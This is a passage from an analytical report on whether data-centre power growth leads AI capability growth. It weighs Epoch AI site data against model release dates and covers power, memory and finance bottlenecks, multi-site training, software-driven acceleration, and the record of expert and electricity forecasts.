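Data-centre plans therefore come years before capability growth and installed capacity comes months before it, while consumption figures are published too late to give advance notice. Even the six-month lead holds only if the developer uses the new site for training straight away, because no new model follows if the chips are used to serve customers.

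The earliest signals are also the least consistent. Late in 2025, Epoch AI used permits and construction progress to forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would open in March 2026. Its database now dates the first 369 MW there to 16 April 2026, very close to the forecast. Meta's Hyperion was harder to predict. Epoch AI once reported that Meta expected to finish the cluster in late 2029 or 2030, but its September 2026 data put Hyperion at 1,676 MW in January 2028.

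Lead times may also lengthen as sites grow. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, though it considers four months plausible. If so, a forecaster who used the typical lead from 2025 sites would expect the models of 2029 too early. Moore and Shiskin would have scored the series lower because its lead would be inconsistent.

### New Carlisle and Abilene against release dates

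Anthropic and OpenAI each have a large site that opened in stages. The table compares Epoch AI's dates for those stages with model release dates, mostly from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Site and date | IT power | A release shortly before | Later releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, 23 June 2025 | 398 MW | Claude Opus 4, 32 days | Opus 4.1 after 43 days, Sonnet 4.5 after 98, Opus 4.5 after 154 |
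| New Carlisle, 23 December 2025 | 626 MW | Opus 4.5, 29 days | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| New Carlisle, 23 March 2026 | 910 MW | | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Abilene, 26 September 2025 | 105 MW | GPT-5, 50 days | GPT-5.1 after 48 days, GPT-5.2 after 76 |
| Abilene, 24 December 2025 | 211 MW | GPT-5.2, 13 days | GPT-5.6, July 2026 |
| Abilene, 23 May 2026 | 421 MW | | GPT-5.6, July 2026 |

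The best candidate for a case where power growth came first is Claude Opus 4.5, released 154 days after New Carlisle's first 398 MW came online on 23 June. The model scored 149.9 on the ECI, six points more than Opus 4.1. A 100-day training run that began on 23 June would have ended on 1 October, leaving 54 days for everything else before release. Such a run could not have produced Sonnet 4.5, which came out only 98 days after the power came online.

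The dates are consistent with power growth coming before the model, but they don't confirm it. Anthropic hasn't disclosed where it trained Opus 4.5, and it had other sites, including Amazon's Madison site in Mississippi, where Epoch AI dates 284 MW to the same day in June. One could also pair Opus 4.5 with the 626 MW step a month later and conclude that power growth came after the model.

Epoch AI expects its operational dates to be within six months of the actual dates 80% of the time. With a six-month error, the 154-day gap could be as much as eleven months, or the site could have opened a month after the model's release.

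Abilene's first step came after GPT-5, so it can't have helped to train that model. Even by the end of 2025, the site's 211 MW was only about 11% of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI was renting. An observer could therefore infer little from a doubling at Abilene about the size of training run OpenAI could carry out.

The biggest problem is that nobody outside the companies knows which site trained which model. Companies also mostly keep secret when training started and ended, and what share of each site's chips was serving customers at the time. Release dates are a poor substitute for the dates when capabilities first existed, because a developer can hold back a finished model. Until companies disclose more, anyone can make power growth appear to come before capability growth by choosing which increase in power to pair with which model.

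### Better models also bring more power

A good model attracts customers, and serving them takes computing. The developer earns more and orders more chips and buildings, most of which come into use a year or two later. Power demand then grows after capability does. This is called reverse causation because the supposed effect, capability, comes first.

Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. He points out that this revenue pays for more compute, which sustains the growth. Companies can also turn revenue into compute much faster than they can build data centres. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 within months of its revenue surge because the building already existed.

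In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors draw this as a loop in which capability raises income, income pays for training compute, and compute raises capability. They also note that AI laboratories fund most of their spending from outside investment rather than current revenue. A third possibility, then, is that investors who expect better models fund buildings and researchers at the same time. A data centre would then open shortly before a better model appeared, even if the improvement came mostly from the researchers' ideas.

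Energy economists often treat electricity use purely as an outcome. In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) multiply demand for computing by the energy needed per unit, and let demand grow with national income. In their baseline, American AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. When they assume that demand responds more strongly to income, electricity use in mid-century is about 150% higher, while different assumptions about prices change it by at most 5%. Electricity use rises steeply even though nothing in the model makes AI more capable, which shows that such a rise does not depend on the fourth premise. But Kim and colleagues assume that demand drives electricity use, so their results are not evidence that it does.

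A series can lead another without causing it, so power demand could be a useful indicator even if AI progress drives it. But reverse causation makes the timing hard to interpret. Google's Papillion site set a power record of 237 MW in early August 2024. This was 40 days before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and almost 17 months after it released GPT-4. Power may have led reasoning models by six weeks, or it may have followed the excitement over GPT-4 by about the time it takes to build a data centre. Moore and Shiskin had the same difficulty interpreting the timing of the money supply.

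### Two rising series always match

Suppose that power P grows by a constant percentage each year and a capability score C rises by a constant number of points:

ln P = ln P₀ + a × t

C = C₀ + b × t

Combining the two gives

C = C₀ + (b/a) × ln(P/P₀)

The score is then a straight-line function of the logarithm of power, so their correlation is exactly 1 even if the two are unrelated. Moving the power series a year earlier or later changes the constant in that function but leaves the correlation at 1. A high correlation therefore can't show that the series are linked, or which comes first. Any steadily growing quantity, such as AI companies' wage bills, would correlate with the score equally well.

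Only departures from trend can show whether power growth comes before capability growth. The table lists Epoch AI's record for power at a single site alongside the best ECI score of any model released by the same date.

| Date | Power record | Best ECI score | Power growth since previous row, annual rate | ECI gain since previous row, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 237 MW | 132.3 | | |
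| February 2025 | 278 MW | 142.3 | 1.3 times | 18 |
| June 2025 | 398 MW | 148.8 | 2.8 times | 19 |
| December 2025 | 626 MW | 154.0 | 2.5 times | 10 |

Across the four dates, the correlation between the logarithm of power and the ECI is 0.94, but the correlation between their growth rates is about −0.3. The ECI rose almost as fast when the power record barely moved as when it grew fastest. Three growth rates are far too few to show that the true relation is negative, and an ECI score can be off by several points. But the 0.94 comes from the same data, so it is little evidence that capability grows faster when power does.

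### The change of pace in 2024

Capability growth has clearly changed pace once in recent years. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew 90% faster from April 2024, at about 15 points a year instead of 8. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024.

Other analyses date the change differently. Epoch AI has also split the ECI at September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, and found that the frontier has since gained 14 points a year and non-reasoning models 6. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the faster METR trend to February or March 2024. The estimates for the time horizon alone are more than half a year apart, which is longer than many of the leads that power growth might have over capability growth.

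The acceleration in capabilities seems real, at least in some fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, using only data up to a given date, and checked how well each curve predicted later results. The ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep.

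The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answers. They also overlap, so their agreement isn't three independent confirmations.

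If power leads capability by six to twelve months, power growth should have picked up between April and October 2023. The largest site in Epoch AI's database had 48 MW in January 2021, 79 MW in January 2023 and 95 MW in June 2023. No site passed 95 MW until August 2024. On these figures, the largest site's capacity did not grow in the ten months before the ECI sped up in April 2024, and jumped four months afterwards.

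This is weak evidence against power growth coming first. The database lacks most sites that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI starts its trend in mid-2024 because its earlier coverage is thin. The dates may also be off by six months, so the Papillion jump could have happened before April. Other series don't help much. OpenAI's figures begin only at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's 13-month doubling time for older supercomputers is a single average for 2019 to 2025, and it is at the upper end of the 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months for the trend since mid-2024.

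Changes in how developers used their computing offer a more direct explanation. Epoch AI links the faster progress to reasoning models, more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer, which all arrived within a few months of each other. But the LessWrong post notes that several non-reasoning models released months before o1-preview were already on the faster METR trend. The cause is still uncertain, but none of the proposed causes requires power to surge first.

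There is also only one change in capability to study, and no well-measured change in power to compare it with. Moore and Shiskin were wary of an average lead based on only two business-cycle peaks.

### A better test

No published study appears to have tested whether changes in data-centre power come before changes in AI capability. Epoch AI's work on acceleration covers only capability, while Kim and colleagues model only electricity.

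A better test would follow individual developers over time instead of the whole industry. It could use an equation like this, with growth measured every quarter:

ΔC(i, t) = m(i) + n(t) + Σ β(k) × Δln P(i, t − k) + error

ΔC is the gain in developer i's best ECI score during quarter t, and Δln P(i, t − k) is the growth in its usable power k quarters earlier. Usable power includes rented sites and is corrected for chip type. The term m(i) accounts for each developer's normal pace, and n(t) removes whatever affected every developer in that quarter, including the common trend.

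If power leads by six months, β should be clearly positive at k = 2. The equation should also include negative values of k, which represent future power growth. Future power can't cause a present model, so a large β there would point to reverse causation or shared expectations. Researchers could also use Epoch AI's method of predicting the next six months from earlier data, once with power and once without. If including power doesn't reduce the prediction errors, it has little value as an indicator.

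The test would miss a power surge that helped all developers equally, because n(t) removes any effect they share. Five developers over eight quarters give 40 observations, but these aren't independent, since the companies rent from the same suppliers and copy each other's methods. A six-month error in an opening date is as long as the lead being tested.

Unplanned delays would be more convincing evidence. If a failed transformer or a lawsuit held up a site by eight months and the developer using it then released its next model eight months late, the model's quality could hardly have caused the site's delay. Epoch AI already records expected opening dates, so researchers could compare them with the actual ones. They would still need to know which models the developer had planned to train there.

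### When software moves first

Capability could also jump without new data centres. If AI systems became good enough at AI research, they could find better algorithms, which would make the next systems even better on the same chips. Revenue would rise next, then orders for new data centres, and finally power demand.

Cunningham and his co-authors work out when this process would sustain itself. They call it a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. It requires

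return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI response > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The authors assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. In Epoch AI's data, the ECI score rises by about 15 points when compute grows tenfold, which makes the ECI response about 6.5 points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that level, a one-point improvement in a model makes research 15% more productive, which improves algorithms enough to add roughly another point.

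The middle term is the least known. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% a point, below the 15% threshold, which would have required productivity to rise about ninefold.

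This result is fragile. The authors think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But they think the gain per point has been rising, so an average over 16 points may understate the latest value. The threshold would also fall to about 7% if algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, so 9% would be enough. If research effort grew fivefold a year instead, the threshold would rise to about 23%. Both changes are within current uncertainty.

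The main objection is that research needs compute as well as ideas. If experiments on large clusters are essential, more capable AI researchers will mostly be waiting for the same chips, and each added point of capability will bring a smaller gain. Some improvements also help only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Either way, power would remain a partly useful indicator, since a software-driven jump would soon stall without more hardware.

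A stall could also come from an imbalance between tasks. Cunningham and his co-authors consider a training process with two necessary parts, where AI can improve only one. If each part starts out using one unit of compute and AI cuts its part's use by 90%, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1, which makes the process 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that part needed no compute at all, efficiency would only double. They call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a while, then slows to the pace of the part that AI can't improve.

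AI's contribution to research appears to be growing. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on choosing the next step in AI research. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less. But OpenAI could make this shift without drawing extra power, so it would not have shown up in electricity figures.

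Much of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and concluded that it didn't adequately support its case about automated research. METR objected to the sample size and framing of Anthropic's staff survey and the granularity of its questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. The productivity estimate in the Mythos Preview system card is also self-reported.

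METR's November study of Anthropic had better access. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that progress at the company had about doubled. Anthropic's system card gives a lower figure for the benchmark trend, based on Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR also counted newer, unreleased models. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

A doubling of the pace could be due to new hardware or to a software-driven acceleration from Claude's work on research. New Carlisle grew from 398 to 910 MW in the nine months to March 2026, and Anthropic then rented Colossus 1 as well. To tell the two causes apart, outsiders would need to know how much compute Anthropic had each month and how it used it. METR had planned to check how the company divides compute between capabilities and safety, but according to Globaia, Anthropic dropped that check before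 METR had reached any conclusions.

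## Whether power is what limits AI growth

A new data centre needs chips, memory, a building, electricity and money, and whichever is scarcest limits how much computing it can provide. If electricity is scarcest, power figures show how fast developers can add computing. If chips or money are scarcest, a forecaster would learn more from chip shipments or lenders' interest rates.

Hazy Research, a group at Stanford University, expressed this as a minimum in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025). In simplified form:

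usable computing = min(computing the power can run, computing the chips can do)

Suppose a developer has 1,000 MW of power but only enough chips to use 800 MW. Adding chips that use another 100 MW would increase its computing capacity by 12.5%, while adding another 100 MW of power would not increase it at all. Hazy Research considers the United States short of energy and China short of chips, because export controls restrict the chips that China can buy or make.

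The formula is a little too strict, because a developer without spare power can still add computing capacity by replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

### The case that power is scarcest

Many people in the industry say electricity is their main problem. When an interviewer asked OpenAI's Sam Altman what would most speed up the supply of compute, he answered "Electrons", according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called AI a power-limited industry, and Google's Sundar Pichai agrees. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would probably build bigger clusters "if we could get the energy to do it". These executives know their own constraints better than outsiders do, but they also want governments to approve power projects faster.

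The delays are easier to check. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Developers who want to generate their own power face a multiyear backlog of gas turbine orders, according to Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*. Mytton also lists substations and transformers among the delays, and thinks the difficulty is getting power to the right place at the right time.

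Data centres can be short of power without a general lack of electricity. In Texas, the maximum output of solar farms rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. Works in Progress reports that in 2020, power at 1 pm was worth 93% as much as power in the most expensive hour, but by 2025 it was worth only 39% as much. Texas has cheap electricity around midday, but a data centre also has to run at night.

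A developer can get more training out of the same power by running its chips for longer or closer to their peak speed. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3 on a cluster only 6 times as fast, because the run lasted 95 days instead of 15 and used more of the chips' peak speed. But the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that these two methods could shrink the cluster needed by at most another factor of 11. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that would cover about 18 months of growth without a bigger cluster.

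Some of the strongest claims about power concern American competitiveness. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. IFP acknowledged in 2024 that memory and chip packaging were also scarce, but singled out power because those shortages affected every country. Power could therefore determine where companies build data centres even if chip supply limited how many they could fill worldwide.

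### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the main Texas grid. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that developers had requested far more power than the grid has ever supplied. The grid operator, ERCOT, immediately suspended Batch Zero, its first group study of large users, and stopped approving the start-up of data centres of 75 MW or more.

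The order may not apply in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that rely entirely on their own generators, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). But on 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. Gas turbines usually need an air-quality permit, so for eight weeks most new projects could not use on-site gas either.

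The agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, and SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid freeze seems to have continued, as National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign on 28 November that ERCOT had ended it. Abbott lost re-election that month to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until legislators pass stricter rules. New York began its own year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*.

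Both the number of applications and local opposition contributed to the Texas pause. In September, ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 GW in its top tier and excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 GW from Batch Zero. At full power, the top-tier projects would together draw nearly three-quarters as much as the grid's record peak of 91 GW. Texas would struggle to supply that quickly regardless of who was governor. However, an official order can stop a site from connecting even where there is enough electricity, so a slowdown in new capacity may result from official restrictions rather than a shortage of power.

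### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Epoch AI's newer guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), acknowledges that a shortage of grid connections has held AI companies back. But it argues that electricity costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for chips can probably pay for power too, even from an expensive source.

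Two of Anthropic's recent deals make it possible to check this. They come from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

- Chips: investors committed $34.5 billion of debt for a little over 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years.
- Buildings: five data centres with 1,428 MW of IT power raised $15.2 billion of debt, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt.
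- Electricity: with a peak PUE of 1.3, 1 GW of IT equipment running at full load all year uses 11.4 billion kWh. Ostrovsky's chart shows an average American price of roughly $0.15 to $0.20 per kWh.

The table spreads the cost of the chips over five years and the cost of the buildings over ten, with interest at rates from the same deals.

| Item, for 1 GW of IT power | Basis | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
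| Chips | $34.5 billion at 5.75% interest | $8.1 billion |
| Buildings | $10.6 billion at 7.75% interest | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity | 11.4 billion kWh at $0.15 to $0.20 | $1.7 to 2.3 billion |

Electricity makes up 15% to 19% of the total. The true share is probably lower, because large industrial users usually pay less than the average price and the debt may not cover the full cost of the chips and buildings. At half the price, electricity's share would be 8% to 11%. The two debts add up to about $45 billion, which is between Epoch AI's general estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt and the $50 billion Huang has given as a possible cost.

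Doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly cost by less than a fifth. If the chips arrived a year before the power did, the developer would pay about $8.1 billion for equipment it couldn't use, as much as paying double for electricity for about four years. This explains why xAI installed gas turbines at Colossus 1 instead of waiting for the grid.

The calculation shows that developers will pay for power, but it doesn't show that they can get it. Turbine orders are backlogged, so a developer who offers more may only take a turbine from another buyer. If all the AI companies bid against each other, total power won't rise until factories make more turbines. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. Money is therefore more likely to solve the problem over five years than over one.

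Using the existing grid better would be quicker than building power stations. Grids have spare capacity except during a few peak hours. Norris and colleagues (2025), whose study Epoch AI cites, found room for 76 GW of new data centres if those data centres cut their use for about 22 hours a year. At the chip prices above, switching off a 1 GW site for 22 hours would waste about $20 million of lease payments. That is trivial for a company spending over $11 billion a year, so cost is clearly not the obstacle. Ostrovsky says data centres would already be doing this if it were easy, and that significant technical problems remain. Texas now requires utilities to cut off new, non-critical large users in some grid emergencies, so some sites will have to cope with interruptions.

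### Memory, chips and money

AI companies are short of computing, but the cause is often unclear. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's customers were running into usage limits and outages because its servers couldn't keep up with demand. A lack of power or chips could have caused this, or Anthropic could have ordered computing cautiously before it knew how many customers it would have.

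Memory, rather than power, could plausibly be what limits AI growth. Alderson, who writes a technology blog, reports that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. AI chips mostly use a different type, called high-bandwidth memory, but the same few manufacturers make both. Alderson thinks most data-centre delays are due to shortages of power, chips, memory or construction workers, and that more money won't help until those shortages ease. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that finding workers is less of a concern, because high salaries should attract them from other jobs. Memory shortages take longer to fix, because a new factory takes years to build, while higher pay can attract electricians within months.

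Lenders have so far been willing to fund very large projects. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt for the programme, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. Broadcom, which profits from sales of TPU systems, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt for chips. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion of chip debt without that promise, but charged 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

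Anthropic is a favourable case because its revenue went on to grow about fivefold by May. Broadcom and two investment firms want to finance more than 20 GW of computing by 2028 with similar loans. At the price of Anthropic's deal, the chips alone would require about $690 billion of debt. The suppliers' guarantees would be worth least in a slump, when the suppliers' own sales would be falling. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that capital spending by five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would need to borrow more or use their savings.

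The Information calls capital the main bottleneck in an article introducing a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies. That may well be true for those companies, since few borrowers can offer lenders a guarantee from Google or Broadcom. If so, a shortage of finance would determine which companies expand before it limited the industry as a whole.

### One training run over many sites

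Even a well-funded developer may not find a single site with enough power for its largest training run. The biggest American power station has a capacity of about 7 GW. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* therefore describes a 10 GW run split across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power station with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity.

The sites would work together through data parallelism:

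1. Each site keeps a full copy of the model.
2. Each site processes part of a large batch of text and calculates how the model should change.
3. The sites send these changes round a ring of fibre-optic cable and combine them.
4. Each site updates its copy and starts on the next batch.

In the worst case, the chips sit idle during the third step. Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters that is updated 1.8 million times in 100 days, or once every 4.8 seconds. The signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre. Each exchange involves about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million billion bits), which takes another 190 milliseconds to send at 6 petabits a second. Together, these delays add less than 5% to the run, or at most five days.

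Epoch AI estimates that the cable would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the server racks $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2% to the total.

The delay from splitting a training run across sites depends heavily on batch size. Epoch AI assumes 1.1 billion tokens per batch, extrapolated from research on how large batches can get before they become wasteful. DeepSeek-V3's largest batches had 63 million tokens. At that size, the sites would have to exchange updates every 0.27 seconds, and the same network could make the run about 80% longer. More cable capacity would reduce the delay, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time would still add about 9% to the run.

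Companies already use relatively simple forms of training across multiple data centres. Google trained Gemini across multiple sites, according to Lockwood, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 km apart. Training over the ordinary internet is much less advanced. Epoch AI found that the largest models trained that way had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models.

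Splitting a training run across sites makes it less dependent on any one of them, but the run still needs 10 GW in total. Every site in Epoch AI's design is larger than 200 MW, so each could face the 55-month wait for a grid connection. The design relies on spare capacity at power stations, and Epoch AI doubts that these particular stations would be ready to provide so much.

Multi-site training also makes the record for power at a single site less informative. If a developer linked 23 sites, the largest would supply about 8% of the run's power. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites for runs of up to about 1 GW and to spread runs of over 10 GW across several. Forecasters would then need to identify which sites share a dedicated network, and cables are much harder to see in satellite images than cooling towers.

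### How to tell which input is short

Idle equipment is the most direct evidence, but prices and delays can also help.

| Scarce input | What an observer would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Power | Delivered chips in storage, high rents for powered buildings, expensive on-site generation |
| Chips or memory | Powered buildings with empty racks, rising chip and memory prices |
| Money | Chips and powered buildings both available, rising interest rates, cancelled orders |

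xAI's turbines at Colossus 1 point to a shortage of grid power. Huawei's site at Horinger suggests the opposite, since about a quarter of the racks in the area are unused and China has trouble getting advanced chips. But weak local demand could also leave racks empty, and neither site can represent a whole country.

Stocks of idle equipment can also be misleadingly small. A developer that expects its grid connection to be late can postpone its chip order, so few chips sit idle even though power is the limit. The delay between a chip's sale and its first use, which Epoch AI assumes is three to six months, would be more informative. If measured delays were getting longer, a shortage of power or buildings would probably be the cause.

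The Texas pause may help test whether power or chips limit AI growth. If power is the limit, developers who were counting on power from ERCOT's grid should have less computing in 2027 than they planned, and their suppliers should have unsold chips or chips in storage. If chips are the limit, the developers will install the same number in other states, and their total computing will hardly change. Tracking Texas sites alone couldn't distinguish these outcomes, because construction there would slow in both cases.

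## What forecasters have done with energy figures

If power limits AI growth, forecasts of power should help predict how capable future models will be. Few forecasters have tried to use them this way. Most predict only AI's electricity use, usually to help people plan grids. Others predict capability from computing, then calculate whether anyone could supply the power required. A few researchers have measured which indicators would change a forecast of catastrophe.

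### Expert forecasts of AI's electricity use

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what share of American electricity would go to training and running AI. The institute questions the panel every month, and *Wave 2* (2025) covers this survey of 277 experts, 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting competitions.

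| Year | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 3% to 6.4% | 3% |
| 2030 | 7% | 5% to 10% | 6% |
| 2040 | 12% | 8% to 19.7% | 10% |

The 2030 figure is close to Berkeley Lab's central forecast, in which AI servers use 55% of 649 TWh, or about 357 TWh. That would be 8.7% of the electricity the United States used in 2024, and closer to 8% of the larger total likely by 2030.

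The experts weren't confident. The typical expert gave a 25% chance that AI's share in 2030 would be below 4.5% and a 25% chance that it would be above 12%. For 2040, disagreement between forecasters accounted for 46% of the total variation and each forecaster's own uncertainty for 54%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly even split across all the panel's questions.

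Some panellists' written reasons show that they based their electricity forecasts on the AI progress they expected. One thought that transformative superintelligence would probably arrive by 2040, and that almost all knowledge work would then rely on AI. Several with low forecasts expected larger models to bring smaller and smaller gains. It would therefore be a mistake to use these forecasts to predict AI capability, because that would count the same opinions twice.

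Other reasons had little to do with how good the models would be. Panellists with high forecasts pointed to huge investments such as OpenAI's Stargate project, and argued that more efficient chips would only lead companies to use more of them. Those with low forecasts doubted that AI companies could keep losing money at the current rate, or expected developers to build abroad. They also pointed out that electric cars could raise total electricity use. If AI used 7% of American electricity and growth in other uses then raised the total by 15%, AI's share would fall to 6.1% with no change in the amount it used.

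Many panellists also relied on published projections, such as one from the Boston Consulting Group that data centres would use 7.5% of American electricity in 2030. This is part of the reason the panel's forecasts agree with those of consultants and research institutes.

### Capacity and capability in the same survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes forecasts of both data-centre capacity and AI performance on a hard programming test, so the two can be compared. The institute put both questions to the same panel between 20 November and 20 December 2025.

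The capacity question was how many gigawatts of hyperscale data centres (those with 100 MW of capacity) would be operating worldwide by the end of 2030. The IEA's figure for 2024 was 36 GW. The median expert predicted 92 GW, the median superforecaster 86 GW and the public 83 GW, all within the IEA's projection of 62 to 108 GW. The experts' forecast implies growth of about 17% a year, far slower than the growth in AI power alone, partly because hyperscale sites also do ordinary cloud computing.

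The programming test was the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

The contrast is striking, but nobody can score the capacity forecast until the end of 2030, so its agreement with the IEA doesn't show that it is accurate. The programming test was also very small. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, so it was about three too low.

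The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a forecast from spring 2026 that AI came close to reaching within weeks. Panellists predicted the longest software task that any AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was slightly below both medians, with more than seven months of the year remaining. An earlier result suggests that this wasn't a fluke. In a September 2025 paper, the Institute found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

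The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original trend for the 50% horizon. They seem to have extended the long-run trend, and a single new model then accounted for nearly all the progress they expected for the rest of the year. Their longer-range forecast was even more cautious. The median expert gave an even chance of an 8-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, whereas doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027.

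The institute asked about capacity and capability separately, so none of this shows that capacity forecasts are useless for predicting capability. It could compare individual panellists' answers on both. If those who expected more gigawatts also expected higher test scores, the panel would at least believe in the link. That belief could be wrong, but researchers would know how strongly experts held it.

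### The record of electricity forecasts

Some early forecasts of computing's electricity use were far too high. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that the digital economy could be using half of the grid's power within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab checked the underlying estimate of the internet's use and found it about eight times too high. Much of the error came from assuming that ordinary equipment drew far more power than it did.

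In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) projected that data centres' electricity use could rise from 61 TWh in 2006 to more than 100 TWh in 2011. Berkeley Lab later estimated that they used only about 70 TWh in 2014. The Conference Board, an American business research group, cites the EPA's projection among past warnings of rapid growth in electricity demand that didn't come true. It also notes that total American demand was fairly flat for two decades while the use of smartphones and the internet grew enormously.

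The forecasters were wrong about electricity, but the internet did transform the economy, as others had expected. An observer who waited for a surge in power demand would have missed the internet's importance, because efficiency gains kept the growth in computing from showing up in electricity use, as they did in data centres during the 2010s.

Recent forecasts have more often been too low. *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) reports that EPRI's estimates were about 60% higher than two years earlier. EPRI now expects data centres to use between 9% and 17% of US electricity by 2030. The Conference Board describes a similar change in forecasts of total US electricity demand, with expected growth over five years rising from 2.6% to 4.7%.

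Grid planners care about these errors for reasons unrelated to AI capability. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) explains that a forecast that is too high can leave customers paying for unnecessary power stations, while one that is too low raises the risk of blackouts. A planner who fears blackouts more than wasted money may sensibly prepare for more demand than is likely. Someone predicting AI models needs the most likely level of demand instead.

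### Gigawatts calculated from AI trends

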